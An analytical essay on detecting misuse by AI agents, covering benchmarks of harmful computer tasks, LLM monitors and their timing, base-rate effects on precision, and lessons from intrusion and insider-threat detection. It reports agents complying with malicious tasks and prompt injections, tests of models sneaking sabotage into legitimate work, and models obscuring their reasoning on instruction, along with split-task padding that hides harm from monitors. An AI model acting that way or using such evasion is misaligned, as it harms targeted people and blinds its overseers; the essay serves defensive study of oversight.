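Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how hard it is to recognise harm from actions in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They wrote 52 malicious tasks for agents that operate a computer directly, such as disabling a firewall, adding a hidden administrator account or wiping system logs. Each agent worked in an isolated environment for up to 15 steps by default, and a program then checked the machine's state, such as whether the firewall was off. For comparison, the researchers also used 52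 ordinary malicious prompts, such as requests to write fake news or explain how to make cocaine.

The agents' own refusals offered little protection. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of the computer tasks and refused 2%. Models that refused nearly all of the ordinary prompts when used as chatbots complied more often when they had a terminal (a text window for typing commands to a computer). Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate on these prompts rose from 4% to 21%.

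The researchers then had language models monitor the agents. Computer tasks were substantially harder for the monitors to judge than conventional chatbot responses, and average accuracy was 77%. Seeing the agent's written reasoning helped modestly, and summarising its actions in layers before judging them improved performance by up to 13%. Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, so a deployer can't work out recall or the false-positive rate from it. The monitors used GPT-4o and three Claude Sonnet models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4. Current models would probably do better.

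One of the tasks shows why an agent's actions can be hard to judge. The user asks the agent to replace "ls", the standard Linux command for listing files, with a downloaded version that contains malicious code. The agent finds the downloaded file, checks its permissions and copies it over the original. An administrator installing an update might take much the same steps. The harm comes from the file's contents, which a monitor reading only the commands would not see.

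An agent's reasoning can supply some of the missing context. If the agent writes that the new file is a trojan, the copying is easy to interpret. But some users in the study stated a bad purpose outright in their instructions. One wanted the firewall off "so I can bypass security restrictions", and an agent might well repeat this in its reasoning. Part of the gain from reading the reasoning could therefore come from users being more candid than a careful attacker would be.

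Access to an agent's reasoning has helped monitors more in tests of misbehaving agents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could slip unwanted actions into a legitimate task. According to OpenAI's summary, monitors that saw only the actions were much less reliable than those that saw the reasoning. But in that test, the agent was hiding something from its user. An agent working for a thief may have nothing to hide from him and may discuss the break-in openly in its reasoning. Or it may believe him and write that the break-in is an authorised test, in which case the monitor learns nothing from the reasoning that wasn't already in the prompt.

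The reasoning may also become less dependable as models improve. OpenAI measures how often models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters or to think about something unrelated to the question. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. When OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered correctly.

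OpenAI ran these tests because it was worried about agents evading oversight, but a malicious user might also try to evade it by telling the agent to keep its notes bland. But OpenAI has so far seen no evidence that Astra can do complex reasoning in hidden form within its notes. And when OpenAI tested the smaller GPT-6 Sol, monitors with access to its actions were significantly better at catching sabotage than those with access only to its reasoning. This result and the UK institute's results favour giving a monitor access to both actions and reasoning.

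Monitors also differ in when they can intervene. OpenAI's misuse monitor can withhold a response before the user gets it. The monitor that reads Astra's reasoning runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action may happen before it does so.

### Testing whether a monitor flags harm in time

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built their benchmark to measure this timing as well as ordinary accuracy. It contains about 6,200 simulated runs. Some are split tasks, and others are prompt injections, in which planted text hijacks an innocent user's agent.

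The split tasks come from an earlier dataset by Chen and colleagues, which provides 582 harmful goals and 583 harmless ones, each divided into a series of user messages. The harmful goals have between three and thirteen parts, with a median of seven. Pramod and colleagues had a Gemma 4 model play the agent, replying to each message in turn and calling tools, and used the same model to make up the tools' output. They also produced a harder version of each harmful run by putting harmless requests into about half of the gaps between the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues had found that such padding makes the harm harder to recognise.

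They tested 17 monitor configurations, which fall into a few main types.

| Type of monitor | What it reads | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single-message | The agent's current message | The agent's action |
| Sequential, intent | Every message so far | What the tasks add up to |
| Sequential, action | Every message so far | The agent's current action |
| Extract and evaluate | Quotations that another model selects from the run so far | The quotations |
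| Input stream | User and tool messages so far | The probability of a harmful goal |
| Guard model | The run so far, as a single block of text | The probability that it is "unsafe" |

Most of the monitors produce suspicion scores, so Pramod and colleagues could compare them using AUC. This is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful run above every harmless one has an AUC of 1.

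The monitors that judged the agent's actions scored an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on prompt injections. Those that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on injections, barely better than guessing.

The way the researchers built the injection runs largely explains this. They started each one from a real record of an agent that had just read a planted instruction, then generated different endings. In the harmful endings the agent obeys the instruction, while in the harmless one it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task. The user and tool text up to that point is identical, so a monitor that scores this text has almost nothing to tell harmful runs from harmless ones, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

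The 0.99 shows that a monitor can detect when an agent has been hijacked. It doesn't measure how well a monitor detects malicious users, because the user in these runs is the victim. The 0.95 on split tasks is the relevant result for inferring user intent.

A deployer has to choose one score threshold, so even a monitor with an AUC of 0.95 can miss many harmful runs if the deployer can tolerate few false alarms. Suppose harmful and harmless runs both have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread. The monitor would then catch about 85% of harmful runs if it could flag 10% of harmless ones, about half if it could flag 1%, and about 22% if it could flag 0.1%. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a 10% limit, which is generous for a service where nearly all users are honest.

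AUC also gives a monitor full credit for a flag anywhere in the run, even after the damage is done. Pramod and colleagues therefore count a monitor's first flag only if it falls within a "harm window". The window starts at the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful and ends with the action that accomplishes the overall goal.

In the main example, an agent drafts a fake email at message 14 to trick people into giving up their passwords. At message 25, it commits to sending the email, and it then collects the passwords and logs in. At message 67, it decides to send the stolen data to the attacker, and at message 68 it does. A monitor gets credit if its first flag comes at message 25 or message 60. It gets no credit for a first flag at message 71, because nobody can get the data back by then. It also gets none for a flag at message 1, because the agent has done nothing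 wrong yet and stopping it would interrupt a task that might be harmless.

By this measure, every monitor did poorly on split tasks, even those with a high AUC. The window is wider in these runs, with a median of 10 messages compared with 2 for injections, so the target was not especially small. The more likely reason is that the harm in a split task builds up gradually, so no single message marks its start as clearly as when an agent suddenly obeys a stranger's email.

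How serious this is depends on what the deployer wants to do. A flag at message 71 is too late to prevent the theft but could still justify banning the account. An early flag is harder to judge. If the user is a thief, the flag is correct, and a deployer might be glad to have it. But the conversation so far may be no different from an honest user's. In that case, the monitor may have reacted to a topic or phrase that happens to be more common in the harmful half of the dataset, which would raise its AUC without making it any better at recognising thieves in real traffic.

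Pramod and colleagues caution that results on their benchmark probably overstate safety, because real adversaries can be more inventive than any fixed set of attacks. The users in the split tasks also don't react to the agent as real users would, because their messages were already in the dataset before it replied. They never rephrase a request after a refusal or change plans when a tool fails, so a monitor can't learn anything from their reactions.

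### Missing authorised look-alikes

These tests label harmful goals and actions, and the benchmark's treatment of refusals shows how much this can differ from judging the user. Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 control runs in which the agent follows a harmful split task up to a certain point and then refuses to continue. These runs serve as controls because a monitor for harmful actions should distinguish an agent that refuses from one that continues. But the user is equally malicious in both cases, and a deployer deciding whether to keep the account would want to know that even if the agent refused.

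The harmless split tasks have harmless goals, so a monitor can do well by recognising what kind of goal the agent is pursuing. This doesn't distinguish the hired tester from the thief, who have the same immediate goal. If each harmful run were paired with an authorised run with identical text, any monitor that reads only the run would have an AUC of 0.5 across those pairs, however well it did on the existing benchmark.

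Real pairs of harmless and malicious runs would rarely be identical, and a monitor of intent would have to use the small differences between them. Tian and colleagues made similar pairs when they rewrote their malicious computer tasks to remove the harmful purpose while keeping the same structure and difficulty. They wanted to know whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed some of the original tasks because it was unwilling or unable to do them. On the rewritten versions, its refusals fell to zero and its success rate rose from 59.6% to 82.7%, so unwillingness explained much of its original failure rate. Running a monitor on both versions would test whether it can detect the purpose as well as the task. To represent the hired tester, the harmless version would also need a record of the owner's permission, and the malicious version would need a user who falsely claims to have it.

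## Why rare misuse produces mostly false alarms

A monitor that could distinguish some thieves from hired testers could still raise mostly false alarms in ordinary traffic, where nearly every task comes from an honest user. Wrongly flagging even a small share of honest tasks can produce far more false alarms than there are thieves.

### From recall to precision

Precision depends on how many malicious tasks the monitor catches and how many legitimate ones it flags by mistake. As a share of all tasks, the catches equal the base rate times recall. The mistakes equal the legitimate share times the false-positive rate. Dividing the catches by the total of catches and mistakes gives Bayes' rule again, written with probabilities instead of odds:

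P(malicious | flag) = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate.

Suppose an agent service handles 1,000,000 tasks a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches 90 of the malicious tasks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign tasks, producing 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is therefore 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9%.

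The flag still raises the chance that a task is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, which helps a deployer decide where to look. But if each task came from a separate account and the deployer banned every flagged one, it would ban about 111 honest users for each malicious one.

Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would still be only 1% if the monitor caught all 100 malicious tasks. For half of the flagged tasks to be malicious, the false alarms would have to fall to 90, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the limit at which Pramod and colleagues report recall, the monitor would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day and its precision would be below 0.1%.

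The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and enforcement figures can't replace it. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), but that count covers only the users it caught, and they may have broken any of several policies, including the one on supported countries. The table shows how the result changes with the base rate, for the same monitor and 1,000,000 tasks.

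| Malicious tasks | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | False-positive rate needed for even odds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.0009% |

As misuse becomes rarer, the number of false alarms barely changes, because in most cases nearly all tasks are already legitimate. Precision falls because fewer of the flagged tasks are real misuse.

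### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Intrusion detection systems scan a computer network's logs and raise an alarm at signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to recognise attacks does. He published a fuller version in 2000 as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

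His example is a small installation with a few dozen users, whose computers produce 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If ten records make up one event, there are 100,000 events a day and two of them are intrusions, a base rate of 1 in 50,000.

With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the installation would have about one false alarm a day. About 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected that people would ignore the alarms by that point.

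He then compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to meeting it, including the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Axelsson doubted that this result would hold elsewhere. The evaluation had included new attacks, and the detectors caught far fewer of them, but he suspected that the harmless background traffic had stayed much the same. If so, the evaluation had not really tested how the detectors handled unfamiliar harmless traffic.

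Axelsson's base rate was a guess, and he wrote that proving detectors could not meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they could. He also acknowledged that the answer depends on what counts as one event, since an intruder using a stolen account might leave traces in many more than ten records.

The unit being scored matters even more for agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in a task. If a monitor scores each call separately, with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, an honest task with 100 calls has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. To keep the false-positive rate at 1% for tasks of that length, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.01% per call. Real errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

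More than twenty years after Axelsson's first paper, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that detectors of unusual behaviour had improved only slightly, while data volumes had grown much faster. Erbacher's example assumes 2.5 terabytes of inbound traffic a day, a figure from 2011, and a false-alarm rate of 0.37%. That traffic contains about 120 million packets an hour, so the detector would raise about 442,000 false alarms an hour. Counting individual packets gives close to the worst case, and Erbacher accepts that the problem is milder when a detector judges whole sessions.

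In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million real alerts raised between 2018 and 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre's security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. The network alerts still missed four of the eleven successful attacks the researchers examined.

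Most of the alerts outside that 0.01% were not detector errors, so the figure is weaker support for Axelsson's prediction than it appears. At least 27% of alerts concerned real attacks that failed. A deployer judging intent would count these as correct because the attackers' intent was malicious, which makes precision at least 27%. The centre runs an open network that anyone on the internet can try to attack, so malicious activity is probably much more common there than among an agent's paying users.

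Another 49% of the alerts were "benign triggers", in which the system correctly recognised an activity that had a legitimate explanation. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic) found that security staff attribute most of their false positives to benign triggers. The hired tester is the equivalent for an agent. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams maintain detection rules, draws on Axelsson to argue that false alarms are structural rather than the result of bad rules. Benign triggers add a second difficulty, because even a detector that recognised the activity perfectly would flag them all.

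### Why test-set precision does not carry over

Researchers need plenty of malicious cases to measure recall, so they put far more into a test set than a deployer would meet. Erbacher cites one intrusion dataset in which 40% of the cases were attacks. Pramod and colleagues' main set of split tasks is about half harmful. They avoided F1 because it changes with the share of harmful runs, and they warn against taking their AUC scores as evidence that the monitors are ready to control real traffic.

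Adjusting to a lower base rate helps only if the new rate is realistic. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, reports a monitor with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. It reports that the monitor's precision is about 60% at a base rate of 8.1%, which the paper describes as realistic. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the monitor's precision would be 0.17%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a similar rate of bad cases, 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of bad cases and has a precision of at least 70%. No model it tested met both thresholds. A monitor that just met both at the 8% rate would have a precision of about 0.3% if only 1 in 10,000 cases were bad.

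However, correcting only for the base rate can make a monitor look worse than it is, because the legitimate cases in a test set are often unusually hard. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested classifiers that look for requests to help with hacking. They ran each classifier on ordinary coding requests and on harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of the ordinary requests and 14.09% of the hard ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 0.2% and 6.71%.

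Flash caught 91.4% of the short attack prompts. The table applies Flash's error rates to three mixtures of cases. The last mixture assumes that 2% of legitimate tasks are as hard as the security questions.

| Mixture | Malicious share | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half attacks, half hard legitimate cases | 50% | 14.09% | 87% |
| Rare attacks, all legitimate cases hard | 0.01% | 14.09% | 0.06% |
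| Rare attacks, 2% of legitimate cases hard | 0.01% | 0.58% | 1.6% |

A deployer that relied on the 87% would greatly overestimate the monitor. One that corrected only for the rarity of misuse would expect 0.06%, which is too low by a factor of 24. The last row also shows that almost half of the false alarms come from the 2% of honest users whose work looks like an attack.

When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they weighted errors on ordinary requests 25 times as heavily as errors on hard ones, and ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This makes sense for a service with very few attackers. If ordinary requests outnumber hard ones by 49 to 1, a one-point rise in the false-positive rate on ordinary requests creates 49 times as many false alarms as the same rise on hard ones. But this weighting also means deliberately accepting more false alarms about honest security workers.

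The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's test of its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor on hard prompts. OpenAI's reported precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of 15% if a tenth of the test prompts were high-risk, and 33% if a fifth were. Neither rate would apply to ordinary traffic, such as requests about recipes and spreadsheets.

### Ways to raise precision

A deployer can send flagged tasks to a second monitor and act only if it flags them too. In the million-task example, suppose the second monitor has the same recall and false-positive rate as the first, and its errors are independent. Together they would catch 81 malicious tasks and flag about 100 legitimate ones. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 45%, but the pair would miss nine more malicious tasks than the first monitor alone.

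Two monitors that read the same record are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose that 1,000 of the original 9,999 false alarms come from hired testers whose records look exactly like those of thieves. The second monitor flags 90% of thieves, so it will also flag about 900 of these testers, plus about 90 (1%) of the other 8,999 legitimate tasks. That leaves 81 malicious tasks among 1,071 flags, a precision of 7.6%. Asking the owner of the target system whether it hired anyone would raise precision much more, because the answer doesn't depend on the record.

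Anthropic has some evidence that different kinds of monitor make different mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe that read the model's activations and a separate classifier made errors that were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than using either alone. The researchers measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so the result suggests that the two monitors miss different attacks, but it doesn't show whether they wrongly flag different honest users.

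Anthropic tried the full system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, or 500 exchanges per million. That rate is very good by Axelsson's standards, but if 100 of the million exchanges were malicious and the system caught them all, precision would still be 20%.

Some two-stage systems are mainly meant to save money. In one cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a cheap probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This reduced the overall error rate but didn't correct the probe's confident false alarms, because those requests never reached the larger model.

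Focusing the monitor on a group with a higher base rate also raises precision. Suppose that half of the 100 malicious tasks are among 10,000 tasks from new accounts that connect through proxies. The base rate in that group is 0.5%, and the example monitor would raise 45 true alarms and about 100 false ones, for a precision of 31%. The deployer would still have to monitor everyone else, or it would miss the other 50 malicious tasks.

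This calculation assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 1% within the group. If the deployer chose the group because its users do security work, its legitimate tasks would be much harder to judge. At Flash's false-positive rate of 14.09% on such requests, there would be about 1,400 false alarms and precision would be 3%. A grouping therefore helps most when it relies on information the monitor hasn't already used, such as how users pay or connect.

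The remaining option is to look for something narrower. *The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited* considers a classifier for malicious web addresses with 99% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. If one address in a million is malicious, about one alarm in 100,000 is correct. The paper contrasts this classifier with a program that flags any outside machine that contacts more than a set number of machines on a network. The program has no false positives because exceeding that number is its definition of scanning.

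That helps a deployer who wants to block all network scanning, but it doesn't help infer whether a user is malicious, because hired security testers scan networks too.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Requests flagged by a classifier went to a less capable model (known as fallback). According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic then narrowed the classifier by rewriting its rules to allow everyday uses, such as interpreting lab results, and retraining it. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

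Cutting false alarms by 85% with no loss of recall would leave about 1,500 in the million-task example and raise precision to 6%. False alarms would have to fall by 99.1% for a flag to be as likely right as wrong. Later reductions are also likely to be harder, because the first ones clear the people who look least like attackers. Fable 5 still falls back when requests involve virology, toxicology or molecular design, where honest researchers and weapon-makers have most in common.

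A narrow search can also find no clear misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards that gave about 50,000 contractors unfiltered access. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

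Anthropic could explain 95% of the flags because it had organised the testing itself and knew who the users were. It would rarely know who a customer's testers were. Although the flag rate was very low, the search may have had a precision of zero, because there may have been no malicious users to find.

### Estimating the base rate

A deployer could estimate the base rate, instead of assuming it, by having people review a random sample of tasks and count the malicious ones. The sample has to include tasks that no monitor flagged, or the estimate will leave out the malicious tasks that monitors miss.

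Measuring how often a rare event occurs requires a very large sample. For the 2025 predecessor of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic measured unnecessary refusals on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were malicious, a sample of that size would contain an average of 0.5 malicious conversations and have a 61% chance of containing none. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about 3 ÷ 5,000, or 6 in 10,000.

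The same sample is much better for measuring false alarms. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations. If malicious conversations are anywhere near as rare as 1 in 10,000, almost all of those 19 users must have been honest.

At that rate, a deployer would need to audit about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding even one malicious task. To estimate the rate to within 20% either way, it would need to find about 96 malicious tasks, which means auditing about 960,000 tasks, nearly the whole day's traffic. Even the larger audit is enough only if malicious tasks are independent of one another. If one thief was responsible for all 100, the day's count would be little help in predicting the next day's.

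Auditing flagged tasks more heavily saves a lot of work. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 flagged tasks would contain about nine malicious ones, so the deployer could roughly estimate the 90 that its monitor catches each day. The misses are much harder to count, because only about 1 in 99,000 unflagged tasks is malicious. If the deployer audited 30,000 unflagged tasks and found nothing, there could still be up to 99 missed cases a day at 95% confidence, so the monitor's recall could be anywhere from 48% to 100%.

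The auditors may also mistake legitimate tasks for malicious ones. If they did so for 1 in 1,000 legitimate tasks, a full audit of the million tasks would find about 1,000 false cases along with the 100 real ones, and the estimate would be eleven times the true number. A second opinion on each suspected case would correct careless mistakes but not mistakes about hired testers, so a reliable estimate would require contacting the owners of the systems involved.

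## What insider-threat programmes found about reading intent

Employers have been trying to detect a few dishonest people among many honest ones for much longer than AI companies have, and some have tested their methods on real staff.

### Baselines and departures from them

Insider-threat software usually starts by recording a baseline of what each employee normally does, such as when they log in, how many files they open and how much they print. It then scores each new day by its distance from that baseline, often in standard deviations, which measure how much the employee's days usually vary. If a clerk opens 20 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5, a day on which she opens 45 is five standard deviations above her average.

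The software can also compare her with other people in the same role, which helps when the whole department is busy. The employer may then add personnel information, such as whether she has resigned, and refer the people with the highest scores to investigators.

Each step can go wrong. The clerk may already have been stealing files while the software was learning her baseline, in which case theft looks normal. Honest work also changes, so a high score means only that she did something unusual. Personnel records might reveal the reason, but privacy rules often protect them. Investigators have time for only a few people, so they may never reach a thief with a middling score.

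### A known insider at a multinational

Researchers rarely get to test a detector on a real company with a known offender. *Validating an insider threat detection system*, by Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues, describes one such trial by a University of Oxford team. A multinational technology company had already caught an insider, who had confessed. The company ran the detector itself and returned only summary statistics, so the researchers never saw the logs or learned what the insider had done.

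The detector built a profile of how each employee and each role used files. It used principal component analysis to reduce many related measurements to two or three dimensions, then measured how far each day fell from the normal profile. A distance of more than four units triggered a "Red" alert, and a distance between three and four triggered an "Orange" one.

The team first ran it on data from December 2014, when the insider was not active, with a baseline of only seven days. It raised about 4,000 alerts on 3,000 of the company's 16,000 employees. The head of security then advised on which measurements mattered most for the thefts the company feared. Using that advice, the team cut the total to about 2,700 and Red alerts from about 1,000 to 297.

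In the run on September and October, when the insider was active, the detector raised 129,797 alerts about 4,129 people, a quarter of the staff. Of these alerts, 42,420 were Red, but the insider's were Orange. An investigator who started with the most severe alerts would have had to review every Red one before reaching the insider's.

The insider did stand out on 29 September by setting off twelve kinds of alert, one for every anomaly the system calculated. Nobody else set off so many kinds in so short a time, and the employees the system flagged averaged about one alert every two days. The insider did not make unusually heavy file requests again until 20 October, so a prompt response might have prevented some of the harm.

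This is encouraging, but the pattern comes from a single person, and the researchers noticed it when they already knew whom to look for. They also had to assume everyone else was innocent. Agrafiotis and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent false alarms could have been attacks the company hadn't discovered, so the trial can't give a reliable false-positive rate.

### Planted insiders in real corporate data

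A larger project simulated offenders because known ones were scarce. DARPA collected computer records from a real organisation of about 5,500 people, at roughly 1,000 actions per person per day. An independent team then added simulated malicious activity, based on real insider cases, to some employees' records. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, reports the results for two months of 2012. The researchers learned which records contained the simulated activity only after they had submitted their detectors' rankings.

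The planted activity affected about 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). The table shows how many of October's 44 malicious user-days each of two detectors ranked near the top.

| Detector | AUC | In top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unusual combinations of behaviour | 0.979 | 2 | 5 | 37 |
| Leader of a small group stealing intellectual property | 0.789 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

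The first detector has a much better AUC, but an investigator with time for 500 user-days would find more than twice as many malicious days with the second. AUC rises when a malicious day moves from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, where nobody will look at it. To find 37 of the 44 malicious days with the first detector, investigators would have to examine 5,000 user-days, more than 99% of them innocent.

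The second detector did well near the top of its ranking because the planted plot, in which three colleagues stole intellectual property to start their own company, happened to resemble the one it was built for. A detector designed for saboteurs found none of the October activity in its top 1,000. An employer that knows how its next insider will behave can therefore search very efficiently, but employers rarely know this.

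General detectors seem to need many weak signals. When Senator and colleagues removed the 29 of 83 measurements that varied least, the AUC of their main detector on September's data fell from 0.970 to 0.793. They concluded that analysts who watch a few obvious signs would miss the telling combinations.

Another method ranked people by their behaviour over the whole month, and the six planted insiders in October came between 30th and 228th. That is far better than searching at random, but to find all six, an employer would still have to investigate 37 innocent people for each guilty one. Senator and colleagues say that explaining an anomaly often requires personnel records, project assignments or work locations, which their data did not include.

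The same programme later tried longer periods. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues combined several detectors over eight months of data, and *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* extended this to sixteen. Both report finding a wide variety of planted scenarios that the developers had not anticipated, so the early results were not due to one scenario that happened to be easy to detect, though they still depend on planted insiders behaving like real ones.

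### The FBI's failed attempt at prediction

After the case of Robert Hanssen, an agent arrested in 2001 for spying for Russia, the FBI tried to predict which employees would turn against it before they did anything wrong. In a talk covered in Dark Reading's *5 Lessons From The FBI Insider Threat Program* (2013), Patrick Reidy, the bureau's chief information security officer, said that the prediction system did worse than random. He gave no error rates. If the system had been reliably worse than random, the FBI could have reversed its predictions and used them, so he probably meant that its scores had no dependable connection with guilt.

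Kate Randal, the programme's lead researcher, blamed bad science. Much of the existing research had looked only at offenders, so it couldn't show whether innocent people had the same traits. The FBI began comparing known offenders with employees it assumed to be honest.

Reidy's slides for a July 2013 talk, *Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI*, compare 65 espionage cases and more than 200 problem employees with a control group of everyone else. On average, the two groups showed no relevant difference in how much data they moved out through any of five routes. Averages were a poor guide because less than 2% of the users moved more than 80% of the data.

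Comparing people with their own baselines worked a little better. In a 90-day period, 21% of the test group moved unusual volumes of data more than once, compared with 12% of the control group, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.75. If an organisation of 10,000 people had ten spies and these rates applied, the signal would flag about two spies and 1,200 other employees.

The control group also changed the bureau's view of motive. Greitzer and Ferryman, in *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools* (2013), cite a study in which nine of ten insiders had been through a serious employment crisis, and nearly all had shown signs of disgruntlement months before they attacked. But Randal said disgruntlement and workplace problems were much less useful for telling offenders from other employees than the FBI had expected. Stress from a divorce, trouble working in a team and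 retaliatory behaviour were better indicators. Both findings can be right if many honest employees are disgruntled too.

Reidy still considered personnel information more valuable than monitoring software. In Nextgov's *Insider Threats ≠ Hackers* (2013), he gives the example of people who print far more than usual on a Friday afternoon. Investigating all of them would waste time, but it might be worth looking at those who had been fired that morning. A dismissal is more specific than a bad mood, and its date is known. He also warned against designing a system around past cases, because the FBI's early version had relied too heavily on lessons from the Hanssen case.

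The FBI shifted its effort from prediction to deterrence and spotting warning signs as they happened. It let employees classify and encrypt their own data, and it added "rumble strips", reminders that the bureau had rules about data and was watching how people used it. For detection, it compared each person's activity with their own baseline, and Reidy recommended collecting at least six months of data before analysing it. He said this approach worked far better than prediction, though the only relevant figures in his slides are the 21% and 12%.

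### High scores on synthetic employees

Companies seldom share records of their staff, and some have a legal duty to follow up any alert, even one from an experiment. Most researchers therefore use the CERT datasets, which a computer program generated. One version simulates 2,000 employees over 18 months, 99 of whom carry out one of four kinds of malicious plan. *Bridging the Gap*, by Glasser and Lindauer, describes how the data was made and discusses the limitations of synthetic data. The main danger is that a detector can get a high score by learning how the program writes attacks.

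*Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to distrust those scores. Five security experts rated the realism of log entries from one to five. CERT averaged 1.78, while logs recorded from real people in a competition averaged 4.25. Many CERT emails are strings of words that no colleague would send, and the experts' main complaint was that the content was random and close to meaningless.

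Yu and colleagues also built their own dataset, in which language models play the staff of three 20-person organisations. Four existing detectors had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.96 on CERT, but between 0.69 and 0.82 on the new data. When trained on CERT and tested on the new organisations, three of the four flagged everything. The new data are also synthetic, so they can't show how the detectors would perform in a real company. But a detector that stops working when the simulation changes has probably learned very little about dishonest employees.

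Language models haven't removed this problem. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) divided CERT logs into windows of ten events. One model rated each window on 17 warning signs, such as after-hours access, and a second judged the sequence of ratings. The best combination had 94.5% recall and 48.6% precision.

These figures are much weaker than they look, because 46% of the windows were malicious. A rule that flagged every window would have an F1 score of 63.1%, and the best combination scored 64.1%. That combination's reported results imply that it flagged about 86% of the harmless windows, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. All of the windows also came from the 99 malicious employees, mostly from around the time of their attacks, so the test included no honest employees. Alghamdi and colleagues say they don't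 claim a false-positive rate for real use.

In one configuration, giving the first model examples of the same employee's past behaviour cut false alarms from 4,490 to 3,447 of 5,161 harmless windows. But recall also fell, from about 90% to 73%, so the history mostly made the system less likely to flag any window, harmful or not. Both models were small and free to download, and the larger had 32 billion parameters. Current models would probably do better.

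In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten models of varying strength on a simulated firm's records. In one plot, an employee called Jax phones his colleague Chris and then logs in to Chris's account. All ten models linked the call to the login, but eight also labelled Chris suspicious or a likely threat. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, cleared him. They cited the fact that the login came from an unfamiliar device and an outside address while Chris was working normally on his own device.

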